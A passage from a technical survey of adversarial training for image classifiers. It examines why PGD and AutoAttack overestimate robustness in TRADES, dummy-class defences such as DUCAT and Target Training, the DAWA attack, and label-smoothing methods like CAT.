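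Li and colleagues describe the PGD figures as validation accuracy and the AutoAttack figures as test accuracy. If the two sets of figures come from different images, sampling differences could shift the gaps slightly, but they are very unlikely to make one run's gap 14 points larger than the other's.

Square was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks on the unstable network. On its own, it left 12.15% accuracy, which accounts for 16.57 points of the 18.30-point gap. Adding the other three attacks lowered accuracy by only another 1.73 points.

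Square's lead suggests gradient masking, as it did for the Xiao defence. If this network's gradients were informative, gradient-based attacks should find more adversarial examples than Square's random search.

A difference in loss functions is a less likely explanation. Square's margin loss could give it an advantage over cross-entropy PGD, but APGD-T also uses a margin-type loss and still did worse than Square. APGD-T is limited on CIFAR-100 because it tries only nine of the 99 wrong classes, but this usually makes little difference. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that a CIFAR-100 network with standard adversarial training had 24.43% accuracy under APGD-T and 24.42% under full AutoAttack.

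The published TRADES network for CIFAR-10 has usable gradients, and an attack that uses them better can lower its accuracy almost as far as AutoAttack does. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lists the network's accuracy as 55.21% under a 100-step cross-entropy attack. A loss designed to reduce rounding errors in the gradient lowers this to 53.27% without any random search, compared with 53.08% under AutoAttack.

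Average results can hide a failure that affects only some seeds. If four runs matched the regular one above and a fifth matched the unstable one, the averages would be 25.27% under PGD and 18.30% under AutoAttack. This gap of about seven points might look like a mild weakness of the method, even though four of the five networks would have an ordinary gap. This may explain LBGAT's large average gap on SVHN.

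### When unstable runs are more likely

Li and colleagues found that unstable runs become more likely with a lower $\beta$, smaller batches, a larger learning rate and more classes. The least stable value of $\beta$ was 1, which is within the range Zhang and colleagues recommended and is the value *Generalist++* uses.

Smaller batches and larger learning rates both make weight updates noisier. A lower $\beta$ weakens the penalty on output changes across the perturbation set. These patterns fit an explanation in which training can reach a state with misleading gradients and is less likely to leave it when the KL term is weak. They also resemble DBAT's results, where a larger weight on adversarial examples raised AutoAttack accuracy considerably.

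The 2019 experiments could not have revealed the problem because AutoAttack did not exist yet. Zhang and colleagues reported that PGD accuracy at $\beta=1$ varied by only about 0.31 points on CIFAR-10, but an unstable run would have looked like a good one in their results.

More recent CIFAR-10 results show no sign of instability at higher weights. Ye and colleagues trained a wide residual network with several seeds and reported averages and standard deviations.

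| $\beta$ | 20-step PGD | APGD-T | AutoAttack | PGD-AutoAttack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.23 ± 0.39 | 47.50 ± 0.33 | 47.51 ± 0.33 | 2.72 |
| 6 | 52.33 ± 0.38 | 49.54 ± 0.08 | 49.53 ± 0.05 | 2.80 |
| 9 | 53.12 ± 0.23 | 49.89 ± 0.15 | 49.88 ± 0.16 | 3.24 |

A run like the unstable one on CIFAR-100 would have produced a much larger spread in AutoAttack accuracy. APGD-T also accounts for nearly all of AutoAttack's successes here, so Square added almost nothing. These results agree with the claim that instability is rarer with fewer classes and higher $\beta$, but they don't cover the settings where Li and colleagues found it most often. Nobody seems to have published an independent repetition of the CIFAR-100 experiment.

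### Measuring whether the attack has converged

Li and colleagues used two measures to examine what happens during an attack. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) estimates how much further an attack could raise its objective from the point where it stopped. For an objective $g$ and a final point $x'$, it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x')=\max_{u\in S(x)}\big\langle u-x',\,\nabla g(x')\big\rangle=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla g(x')\|_1-\big\langle x'-x,\,\nabla g(x')\big\rangle,$$

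where the second expression ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values. FOSC is zero when the local gradient offers no way to improve within the perturbation set. It is high when the attack has stopped on a slope that it could still climb.

In the one-pixel example from the discussion of FGSM, the attack stops at a change of 8 on both networks. With the margin as the objective, the straight network's gradient there is 0.1 and points towards the limit that the attack has already reached, so FOSC is $8\times0.1-8\times0.1=0$. The curved network's gradient there is −2.5 and points back towards the peak, so FOSC is $8\times2.5+8\times2.5=40$.

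The other measure, step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS), compares gradient directions at different steps of the same attack. A value near 1 means that the gradients pointed in similar directions throughout the attack. A low value means that the direction changed sharply during the attack, so the gradient at one step was a poor guide to the next. SGCS uses points along the attack's path, whereas gradient alignment uses a random change to the input.

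Li and colleagues concluded from these measures and the results of the inner maximisation that gradient masking causes the overestimation. They treat a high FOSC as a warning sign. It shows that the attack hasn't finished its search, but it can't show that there was an adversarial example left to find. Square's results provide that evidence.

A low FOSC is less informative. If a network's logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, FOSC is also zero, even though PGD may not have moved at all. FOSC can therefore detect masking caused by a rugged loss surface but miss masking caused by vanishing gradients. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) includes FOSC in a quick check that runs before attacks that need more compute, and reports that 92% of the configurations the check flagged did have masking. But the check combines FOSC with another measure, and the 92% figure doesn't show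 how many masked networks the check missed.

### Overfitting to the training attack

Li and colleagues argue that an unstable network has overfitted to its training attack. Their evidence is that the network is sometimes more accurate on adversarial training examples than on the clean training images. An adversarial perturbation is meant to make the network's output worse, so it should not help the network classify the image correctly.

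The reversal resembles label leaking, but it occurred even though the TRADES attack takes ten steps and ignores the true label. Either precaution was enough to prevent label leaking in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments. The reversal therefore makes it more plausible that DBAT could also learn to recognise ten-step PGD perturbations.

The KL objective suggests a simpler way for the reversal to happen. Suppose that a network with three classes gives a clean image the probabilities 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, the first for the true class. The prediction is wrong. The attack can reach two points:

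| Point | Output probabilities | KL divergence from clean output | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.11 | correct |
| B | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.09 | 1.61 | wrong |

A cross-entropy attack would choose B. The KL attack chooses A because A changes the output more, even though it corrects the mistake. If enough training examples are like this one, accuracy on the KL attack's examples can exceed clean accuracy without the network recognising any pattern in the perturbations. Uncertain predictions leave the most room for such changes, and they are probably more common with 100 classes than with ten.

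This would be an objective mismatch in the training attack. The KL term still trains the network to give similar outputs at the clean image and at A, but the training step ignores B, where an attacker could cause an error. Overfitting to the attack and a mismatched objective could therefore produce the same reversal, and comparing training accuracies can't distinguish between them.

Overfitting to the training images is a different problem. The unstable run had higher PGD accuracy than the regular run on images outside the training set, and memorising training images should not cause that. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that TRADES can fit adversarial examples even when the training images have completely random labels, whereas standard adversarial training may fail to converge. TRADES can evidently memorise a great deal, and it is the more stable of the two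 methods in that setting.

Li and colleagues also tried adversarial weight perturbation, which trains against small worst-case changes to the network's weights as well as to the images. Researchers use it to help robustness carry over to new images. All ten runs were still unstable, which is further evidence that ordinary overfitting to the training images isn't the main cause.

### Recovery and the noise remedy

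Some unstable TRADES runs recovered during training without any intervention, and their PGD accuracy stopped overestimating robustness. In an earlier experiment, collapsed FGSM networks recovered only after researchers replaced FGSM with PGD for a few batches. The TRADES runs recovered with the same training attack they were using when they became unstable, so either the attack must still have found some useful examples or the weights must have moved out of the bad state by chance.

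Because a run can recover, the measured gap can also depend on when training stops. If a researcher saves the network at its highest PGD accuracy, the saved weights will probably come from an unstable period, even if the run would have recovered later.

Based on these recoveries, Li and colleagues developed a remedy to apply during training. They monitor FOSC and add Gaussian noise to the input images when it exceeds a threshold, which suggests masking. Training can otherwise proceed as usual. They recommend this remedy to reduce the overestimation at its source, along with choosing more stable settings or retraining a network that turns out to be unstable.

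Noise could plausibly help here, because it prevents the network from relying on its behaviour around one exact image and moves the small region from which the KL attack starts. But an improvement with noise would not show why it worked, since noise could smooth the loss surface, give the attack better starting points or move the weights out of a bad state.

### Testing the explanation

The regular and unstable runs trained on the same images with the same kind of attack. If learning only from PGD-type examples were enough to cause a large gap, both would have one. The seed experiment therefore rules out, at least as a general rule, the simplest version of the explanation Levi and Kontorovich proposed for DBAT.

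The training attack may still cause gaps that depend on the random seed, because training can weaken the attack it uses. Small random differences early in training could grow this way until one network is far less robust than another trained with a different seed.

Li and colleagues replaced the KL training attack in TRADES with ten-step PGD on cross-entropy, and the instability disappeared. This suggests that the attack's objective contributes to the instability, even though both attacks take repeated steps along the sign of a gradient.

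But replacing the KL attack with a cross-entropy attack removed the inflation in PGD accuracy, which counts against the idea of a defence oriented towards PGD. Researchers usually use cross-entropy when they test with PGD, so the new training attack is closer to the test attack than the KL attack was. If networks specialised in the attack they trained on, the replacement should have increased the inflation. An objective that searches for errors seems to make a better training attack than one that searches for any change in output.

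Replacing the KL attack with a cross-entropy attack changes more than the objective, because the cross-entropy attack uses the true label and does not start where its gradient is zero. Starting the KL attack further from the clean image would test whether the weak start is responsible. Excluding perturbations that raise the true class's probability would test whether harmless examples like A are the problem.

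The breakdown by attack is also evidence against overfitting to the KL training attack alone. The unstable network resisted all of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks better than it resisted Square, although their objectives and step sizes differ from the KL attack's. If the network had learned only the points reached by the KL attack, it should have been vulnerable to a gradient-based attack with a different objective. Gradient masking explains the wider resistance better, and the interaction with the training attack may explain how the masking developed.

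In ExGrad, by Ye and colleagues, the gap instead grows steadily with a training setting, and gradients still lead to the adversarial examples that PGD misses. ExGrad trains on ten-step PGD and chooses each weight update by predicting how much it would increase the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class at the PGD examples. The update combines gradients from clean images, PGD examples and PGD examples with perturbed weights, and a radius $R$ limits how extreme the combination can be. On CIFAR-10, raising $R$ from 0.8 to 1.2 increased PGD accuracy from 56.51% to 59.23% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 51.25% to 49.96%, so the gap grew from 5.3 to 9.3 points.

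At $R=1.2$, accuracy was 57.48% under APGD-CE and 49.98% under APGD-T, and Square and FAB lowered it very little further. These results fit attack-specific overfitting better than the TRADES results do. Training harder on the points that PGD reaches improved accuracy under PGD, but a targeted attack could follow the gradients to other errors.

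## Dummy-class training, where AutoAttack also overestimates

The comparison with standard adversarial training left DBAT's separate classes as the most likely cause of its unusually large gap. Another group built a defence on the same idea in 2024 and called the extra classes dummy classes. In one of its experiments, a network with such classes did well under PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack, as Levi and Kontorovich's explanation predicts. The finished defence had a gap of only four points, but in 2026 a new attack cut its accuracy to about half the AutoAttack figure.

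### The hard-label experiment

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024, revised 2025), by Yanyun Wang and colleagues, describes the defence. To find out which images adversarial training fails on, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and Consistency-AT, then attacked all four with ten-step PGD. For more than 80% of the test images, either all four networks classified the attacked image correctly or all four got it wrong. Wang and colleagues concluded that it is too strict to require a network to put a perturbed image of a cat in the same class as a clean one. The overlap shows that the same images are hard for all four methods, but not that the labels cause the failures.

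Wang and colleagues then trained a network with twenty outputs. A clean image of class $y$ had the label $y$, and its PGD copy had the label $y+C$, where $C$ is the number of original classes. The network had high accuracy on clean images and under ten-step PGD, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. They published this result as a chart, without the numbers. They call the effect "fake robustness" and say the network overfitted to its PGD training examples.

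These are DBAT's labels. The merging rule is also the same, because mapping the highest of the twenty outputs back to its original class gives the same answer as taking the maximum of each pair. There are three main differences. The training attack is untargeted, whereas DBAT's uses random targets. The network is smaller than DBAT's. In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker doesn't know the merging rule.

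That last difference weakens the collapse as evidence for attack-specific overfitting. An untargeted PGD attack that ignores the merging rule can push a cat image into the adversarial cat class, which still counts as cat. AutoAttack ignored the rule too, but its targeted runs aim at particular classes. Some or all of the gap could therefore come from PGD having the wrong objective. Running PGD on the merged outputs would show how much. Levi and Kontorovich did that for DBAT and found a gap of 14.5 points.

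### Two-hot labels

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to link the two classes of each pair by dividing a label's weight between them, which they call a two-hot label. The full method is called DUCAT, short for dummy classes-based adversarial training. For a clean image $x$ and its perturbed copy $x'$, the loss is

$$-\alpha\big[\beta_1\log p_y(x)+(1-\beta_1)\log p_{y+C}(x)\big]-(1-\alpha)\big[\beta_2\log p_{y+C}(x')+(1-\beta_2)\log p_y(x')\big].$$

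Here $\alpha$ sets the balance between clean and perturbed images, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much of each label goes to its main class. Setting $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to 1 gives the hard labels used in the failed experiment.

Wang and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta_1=0.75$ and $\beta_2=1$. With these values, a clean cat image is labelled 75% cat and 25% adversarial cat, while a perturbed one is still labelled 100% adversarial cat. This is a little odd, because they argue that softer labels stop the network from memorising hard-label adversarial examples, yet their settings keep the labels of those examples hard. If the labels improved the AutoAttack result, the improvement must come from the labels of the clean images.

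The table compares DUCAT with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Both use the same small residual network, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | Natural accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.92 | 51.81 | 50.34 | 46.74 |
| DUCAT | 88.81 | 65.10 | 62.71 | 58.61 |

Natural accuracy rises by almost 6 points and AutoAttack accuracy by almost 12. The best of the 18 other methods Wang and colleagues list for comparison had 53.65% accuracy under AutoAttack. The gap between accuracy under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack is 4.10 points, barely more than the 3.60 points for the standard network, so the gap alone would not have revealed a problem with the defence.

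The timing of the new labels also mattered. Training lasts for 130 passes through the images, and on CIFAR-10 DUCAT begins at pass 105, after standard adversarial training. When Wang and colleagues began it at pass 100, the gap between ten-step PGD and AutoAttack grew to as much as 20 points, which they again attribute to overfitting to PGD. The learning rate was ten times higher in those five extra passes than afterwards, so the strength of the updates may matter as much as their number. DBAT uses its adversarial classes from the first pass. If the hard-label network did too, part of its collapse may come from timing rather than from its labels.

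### Two conditions for success

Yunrui Yu and colleagues explain why the AutoAttack figure is wrong in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, from March 2026. An ordinary attack counts an image as broken when any other output overtakes the true class:

$$z_y<\max_{i\neq y}z_i.$$

With the merging rule, the final prediction is wrong only when an output outside the pair overtakes both of its members:

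$$\max(z_y,z_{y+C})<\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+C\}}z_i.$$

The second condition implies the first, since an output that exceeds both members of the pair exceeds $z_y$. The reverse isn't true. If $z_{y+C}$ is the highest output, the attack reports a success even though the classifier still gives the right answer.

A cat-and-dog classifier with four outputs, one real and one dummy for each class, illustrates how this affects an attack on a picture of a cat. The table gives the logits at the original picture and at two points an attack could reach. It also gives the cross-entropy for the cat output alone and for the cat output and its dummy combined, $-\log(p_y+p_{y+C})$.

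| Point | Cat | Dog | Adversarial cat | Adversarial dog | Cross-entropy, cat | Cross-entropy, pair | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | −1.0 | 0.31 | 0.02 | cat |
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 4.07 | 0.05 | cat |
| B | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 0.77 | dog |

At A, the adversarial cat output is four points higher than the cat output, but the merging rule maps the prediction back to cat. At B, the dog output is higher than both cat outputs, so the prediction is wrong. An attack selects A over B if it maximises cross-entropy for the cat output or the margin by which another output exceeds it, but selects B if it maximises cross-entropy for the pair.

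The logits at the original picture give cat a probability of 0.74 and adversarial cat 0.25, close to DUCAT's labels. In the cross-entropy gradient, each wrong output is weighted by its probability, so adversarial cat gets 93% of the total weight on the three outputs besides cat. The attack therefore starts by mainly raising the only one of the three that can't cause an error. A network that had learned hard labels perfectly would give adversarial cat almost no probability on a clean picture, so an attack on it would not start with this bias. Two-hot labels may therefore have raised AutoAttack accuracy partly by misdirecting AutoAttack. Testing the hard-label network with an attack on the pair would show whether two-hot labels also added any robustness.

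A margin loss is even less effective, because it pushes up only the highest output besides $y$, which is usually the other member of the pair. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that 100 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack left 73.03% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network with standard training plus DUCAT, ten points more than PGD with cross-entropy left. On most networks without extra classes, a margin loss is about as strong as cross-entropy or stronger.

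### How DAWA attacks both classes

DAWA lowers both members of the pair at once. Its untargeted loss is

$$w\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,y)+(1-w)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,y+C),\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y-z_{y+C})}}.$$

The scaled logits $\tilde z$ are the network's logits divided by the difference between the two largest, which prevents the gradient from vanishing when the logits are large. The weight $w$ gives more emphasis to whichever member of the pair is currently higher, and the constant $c$ sets how sharply that emphasis shifts. The attack treats $w$ and the divisor as fixed when it computes the gradient.

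A very large $c$ pushes the weight to practically 0 or 1, so the attack lowers one cat output at a time while the other rises, the same alternation that DBAT's maximum could cause. With $c=1$ and unscaled logits, $w$ equals cat's share of the pair's probability, and the gradient is exactly that of $-\log(p_y+p_{y+C})$. Both cat outputs then go down and both dog outputs go up. When Yu and colleagues varied $c$ on the standard-training DUCAT network, the attack worked best at a $c$ of about 2 and weakened as $c$ approached 100, where the weight is practically 0 or 1.

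The rest of the attack is PGD with a random start, momentum and a step size that shrinks on a fixed schedule. It stops early only when the merged prediction is wrong, so the complete classifier really does misclassify every image recorded as broken. The basic version takes 100 untargeted steps, and a longer version takes 1,000 steps and adds targeted runs.

### Results on six models

Yu and colleagues attacked six DUCAT models, three for each dataset. Each row names the training method that Wang and colleagues combined with DUCAT. PGD ran for 100 steps.

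| Dataset and method | PGD | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps | PGD minus AutoAttack | AutoAttack minus longer DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 62.71 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 | 4.10 | 29.09 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 57.81 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 | 7.63 | 10.35 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 63.80 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 | 6.62 | 25.86 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 29.56 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 | 4.36 | 14.65 |
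| CIFAR-100, MART | 34.32 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 | 6.88 | 10.11 |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 30.73 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 | 5.07 | 11.45 |

AutoAttack overestimates robust accuracy by at least 10 points on every model and by 29 points on the one with the best published result. The gap has little to do with computing power, since on that model DAWA took three steps to bring robust accuracy below AutoAttack's final figure, while AutoAttack takes about 4,900 steps.

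A small gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is therefore no proof of robustness. On both datasets, the models with smaller gaps have larger overestimates. With only three models per dataset, this could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that a defence that makes both attacks miss adversarial examples to the same degree raises both accuracy figures together, which keeps the gap small.

The new figures also reverse the comparison with ordinary training. Without dummy classes, Wang and colleagues' three methods had AutoAttack accuracies of 46.70% to 47.72% on CIFAR-10 and 25.00% to 25.39% on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack is fairly reliable on such networks because they have no merging rule to distort its results. Under DAWA, the versions with dummy classes are 7 to 17 points worse on CIFAR-10 and 8 to 14 points worse on CIFAR-100. DUCAT still improves natural accuracy but reduces robustness.

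The chart at the start of Yu and colleagues' paper gives different values for the standard-training CIFAR-10 model: 60.64% under PGD, 56.80% under AutoAttack, 35.60% under the short version of DAWA and 26.42% under the long one. The natural, PGD and AutoAttack figures in their results table exactly match Wang and colleagues' published averages for all six models, so Yu and colleagues probably copied them. If so, the PGD runs did not use the same step schedule as DAWA, although they say that all settings were identical. These discrepancies don't change the main result, because the drop from AutoAttack to the longer DAWA is about 30 points in both sets of figures.

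Other claims for DUCAT rely on the same kind of AutoAttack run and need the same caution. Wang and colleagues report 58.77% accuracy for a wider CIFAR-10 network and 62.74% for one trained with a million artificial images. They also report that DUCAT's advantage grows when the attacker can make larger pixel changes. At a limit of 16/255, AutoAttack accuracy was 28.00% for DUCAT and 13.70% for standard training. They take this as evidence that the network has learned to perceive adversarial images in general. The advantage could equally grow because the attack uses the larger limit to push images into a harmless class.

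### Can the defender hide the pairs?

The 2025 revision of the DUCAT paper predates DAWA, but in it Wang and colleagues already give two answers to an attack that uses the pairing. First, they argue that such an attacker would know more than their threat model allows. The attacker has the network's weights and can see that it has twenty outputs, but the merging rule is not part of the network, and the defender can shuffle the dummy classes to hide which one belongs to which original class. The attacker would have to work out the pairs from repeated queries.

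DUCAT's own labels undermine this argument. They train the network to assign about 25% probability to "adversarial cat" when it sees a clean cat, so an attacker with the weights can find the pair by running a few clean cats through the network and seeing which class usually ranks second. Finding the pairs for ten classes takes only a few dozen images. More fundamentally, hiding the pairs makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove any.

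The second answer is an experiment with targeted attacks, which might bypass the dummy classes by aiming at other classes. Wang and colleagues ran ten-step PGD towards a randomly chosen original class. DUCAT's accuracy was 70.23%, compared with 65.10% under untargeted PGD, so they concluded that the untargeted attack is more dangerous.

The figures for standard training suggest instead that DUCAT's lead under untargeted PGD probably came from the attack drifting towards the partner class, because the lead vanished when the drift stopped. PGD aimed at a single random class is a weak attack on any network, and the standard network's accuracy rose from 51.81% under untargeted PGD to 73.02% under the targeted version. DUCAT was 13 points ahead of standard training under the untargeted attack and almost 3 points behind under the targeted one, even though it classified more clean images correctly.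 With Consistency-AT, a lead of more than 13 points also turned into a small deficit. A much better test would have tried every wrong class in turn and counted an image as broken if any run changed the merged prediction.

### Target Training, the earlier version of the design

The idea is older than both groups believed. In *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, Lindqvist (2020) doubled a network's outputs, assigned one half to altered or copied images, and merged each pair at inference by adding the probabilities. Lindqvist called the method Target Training and presented the mismatch as its purpose, since the extra classes were there to attract attacks. Levi and Kontorovich call their idea completely novel in adversarial training, and Wang and colleagues name a 2023 method for ordinary training as the only earlier work with dummy classes that they knew of.

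One version of Target Training needs no adversarial examples. Each training batch contains every image twice, once with the label $y$ and once with $y+C$. Because the two copies are identical, the network does best by giving each label a probability of about one half. An attack that looks for the smallest image change that alters the prediction then needs to change almost nothing. One handwritten 3 had probabilities of 0.776 for its original class and 0.224 for the extra one. After the Carlini-Wagner attack, they were 0.492 and 0.508. The attack stopped just after the extra class took the lead, and merging the two classes still gave a prediction of 3.

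On CIFAR-10, this network had 86.7% natural accuracy and 85.6% accuracy after 1,000 iterations of the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. After 100,000 iterations, accuracy was slightly higher, at 86.2%. An attack that does no better with a hundred times more computation is usually optimising the wrong quantity. Lindqvist reads the result as proof that the defence works as intended, and in a sense it is.

Against attacks that don't minimise the perturbation, such as PGD, Target Training trains on examples from that attack, labelled $y+C$. DBAT, which came three years later, is nearly the same method with random targets added. Lindqvist deliberately tied the extra classes to one kind of attack, assuming that the attacker would use the kind the defender had trained on, and suggested adding another set of classes for each further kind.

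Lindqvist's section on adaptive attacks names the obvious ones, targeted attacks and attacks without gradients. Either could defeat the defence, but Lindqvist placed both outside the threat model, even though the attacker supposedly knows exactly how the defence works. Such an attacker would choose a target from another pair.

The transfer tests give some idea of how far a better attack might have lowered accuracy. Lindqvist made examples on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, which has no extra classes to misdirect an attack, and tested them on Target Training. Accuracy was 36.8% on PGD examples and 34.7% on examples from a high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack. When Lindqvist ran attacks of this type directly against Target Training, accuracy never fell below 72.1%. Direct attacks should be stronger than transferred ones, so most of the apparent robustness probably came from misdirection. The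 PGD attack was also rather weak, since it left even the undefended network with 32.7% accuracy.

The defended network kept 89.0% accuracy under ZOO, an attack that uses only the network's output scores, and Lindqvist took this as a sign that the defence does not mask gradients. That may be right, but an attack without gradients can target the wrong output just as easily. ZOO was also a poor test of the defence, because the undefended network kept 81.5% accuracy under it.

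### What this means for DBAT

DAWA's results do not carry over directly to DBAT, which Yu and colleagues did not test. DBAT's 40.08% accuracy under AutoAttack was measured with an attacker who knew the merging rule. When the attacker ignored the rule, as in the DUCAT evaluation, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.31%, so attacking the right outputs had already removed about 10 points of overestimation. Levi and Kontorovich give no PGD accuracy for an attacker who ignores the rule, so the gap between DBAT's PGD and AutoAttack accuracy under DUCAT's test conditions is unknown.

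There is also a mathematical reason to expect DAWA to lower accuracy less here. Its loss behaves much like cross-entropy on the summed probabilities of each pair, and DBAT has already scored 39.81% under AutoAttack with the probabilities summed this way. A further fall of 29 points would be surprising, provided that Levi and Kontorovich passed suitable values to AutoAttack.

Yu and colleagues argue that attacking the merged output as a single entity is not enough, but they don't report running AutoAttack on DUCAT's merged outputs. That test would show whether AutoAttack itself fails on dummy classes or would work if it attacked the outputs that decide the prediction. DBAT's results favour the second possibility.

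The DUCAT results also bear on whether adversarial classes specialise in PGD. The short version of DAWA takes PGD-type steps, and the longer version adds targeted runs. On the CIFAR-10 model with standard training, the short version came within 2.5 points of the longer one. On the other five models, the two differed by 0.8 to 6.0 points, about the size of an ordinary gap. With the right loss, steps similar to those of the training attack find most of the known adversarial examples. If DUCAT's classes specialised in PGD, changing the loss should not have been enough to find these examples.

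DBAT is harder to explain. Its PGD attack already took the merging rule into account and still left 54.61% accuracy, so that figure can't come from the kind of objective mismatch that protected DUCAT. The short version of DAWA would be a useful next test, since it changes the loss and the step sizes but keeps PGD's basic method. If it lowered DBAT's accuracy to about 40%, the gap would come from the way Levi and Kontorovich ran PGD. If accuracy stayed near 54%, AutoAttack's targeted or gradient-free searches would more likely be the cause.

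## Methods that reweight examples or change labels

Some defences without adversarial classes have much larger gaps than DBAT. Like standard adversarial training, the three methods in this section train on PGD examples, but they change the outer loss, which the weight updates minimise once the training attack has found those examples. Customized Adversarial Training (CAT) softens the labels. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) and misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) give some images more weight than others.

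### CAT and its 39-point gap

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) gives each training image its own perturbation limit $\varepsilon_i$ instead of using the same limit for all of them, because some images lie close to a class boundary. A network that has to classify everything within 8/255 of those images correctly may distort the boundary elsewhere. Each limit starts at zero. Whenever an image comes up in training, PGD attacks it with a slightly larger limit. If the attack fails, the image keeps the larger limit, up to a fixed maximum; otherwise it keeps the old one.

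The label depends on the limit:

$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is the ordinary label, with all its weight on the true class, $u_i$ is a random set of class probabilities, and $c$ is a constant. With $c=10$ and a limit of 8/255, for example, a CIFAR-10 label gives the true class an average of 72% and each other class about 3%. Cheng and colleagues reason that a network shouldn't have to predict a class with full confidence when an attack has moved the image towards a boundary.

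The CAT paper reported 93.48% natural accuracy and 73% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, when the best earlier model had 58.6% under PGD. Levi and Kontorovich list CAT with 89.61% natural accuracy, 73.38% under PGD and 34.78% under AutoAttack. The lower natural accuracy suggests that their row describes a different network. In that row, accuracy is 38.60 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so AutoAttack broke more than half of the images that CAT classified correctly under PGD. On CIFAR-100, where they give no PGD figure, CAT's 16.82% under AutoAttack is the lowest of the defences they compare.

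Levi and Kontorovich explain AutoAttack's result by citing Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021), who found that CAT suffers from obfuscated gradients, a type of gradient masking. Cheng and colleagues had noticed a symptom of this in networks trained with smoothed labels, which tended to do better against PGD than against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a margin loss. They then proposed a version of CAT with a margin term in its training loss, and reported 71% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner. AutoAttack's result suggests that both PGD and Carlini-Wagner greatly overestimated the robust accuracy.

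The individual limits may explain CAT's low robustness, because the network never trains on large perturbations of an image whose limit stays small. But they don't explain why PGD misses the resulting errors, since the test attack searches the full 8/255 around every image.

### Smoothed labels and imbalanced gradients

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how smoothed labels can cause PGD to miss adversarial examples. The margin loss, $\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y$, rises if the highest wrong logit goes up or the true class's logit goes down. These two effects can require opposite changes to a pixel. If the gradient of one term is much larger, it determines the direction of the step, even when following the other gradient would lead to an adversarial example. Cross-entropy also contains the term $-z_y$, so it has the same weakness.

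Suppose an attack may change a single pixel value by up to 2 units in either direction. The true class's logit starts at 3 and the wrong class's at 1. Each unit of increase lowers the true logit by 0.8 and the wrong logit by 0.3, so the margin loss rises by 0.5. PGD therefore increases the value to its limit, where the logits are 1.4 and 0.4 and the prediction is still correct. Decreasing the value raises the wrong logit slowly at first and then steeply, to 5 at the limit, while the true logit reaches only 4.6. An attack that maximised only the wrong logit would have decreased the value and succeeded.

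Ma and colleagues built the Margin Decomposition (MD) attack on this idea. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, MD uses only one of the margin loss's two terms, switching terms from one restart to the next, and then it uses the full loss. The step size starts at twice the perturbation limit and shrinks.

They used MD to test what label smoothing does by itself. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same design with and without it, and measured these accuracies:

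| Training | FGSM | PGD | MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 48.09 | 10.86 | 0.00 |
| Standard adversarial | 56.88 | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| Standard adversarial, smoothed labels | 59.10 | 51.15 | 44.54 |

In adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD by almost 6 points but left accuracy under MD practically unchanged. The gap between the two accuracies grew from 0.6 to 6.6 points, although both networks were trained on PGD examples. Smoothing also added almost 11 points of false robustness to the network trained without adversarial examples, and specialising in a training attack can't explain that gain.

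Ma and colleagues explain that smoothed labels train the network to give all wrong classes the same probability. This makes the wrong classes' logits respond less to changes in the image, so the gradient of the true class's logit dominates.

They did not test CAT, but several defences they did test have similar results. Adversarial interpolation changes both images and labels. Bilateral training perturbs the labels of PGD examples. Sensible training keeps ordinary labels but stops its attack on each image once the loss reaches a threshold.

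| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Natural accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 89.61 | 73.38 | 34.78 | 38.60 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 73.05 | 36.46 | 36.59 |
| Sensible training | 91.51 | 60.61 | 34.19 | 26.42 |
| Bilateral training | 90.73 | 61.20 | 36.61 | 24.59 |

CAT has features of all these methods, since it softens labels and limits the attack on each image. Imbalanced gradients could therefore plausibly explain its gap. Running MD on CAT would test this. The result for sensible training shows that smoothed labels aren't the only possible cause.

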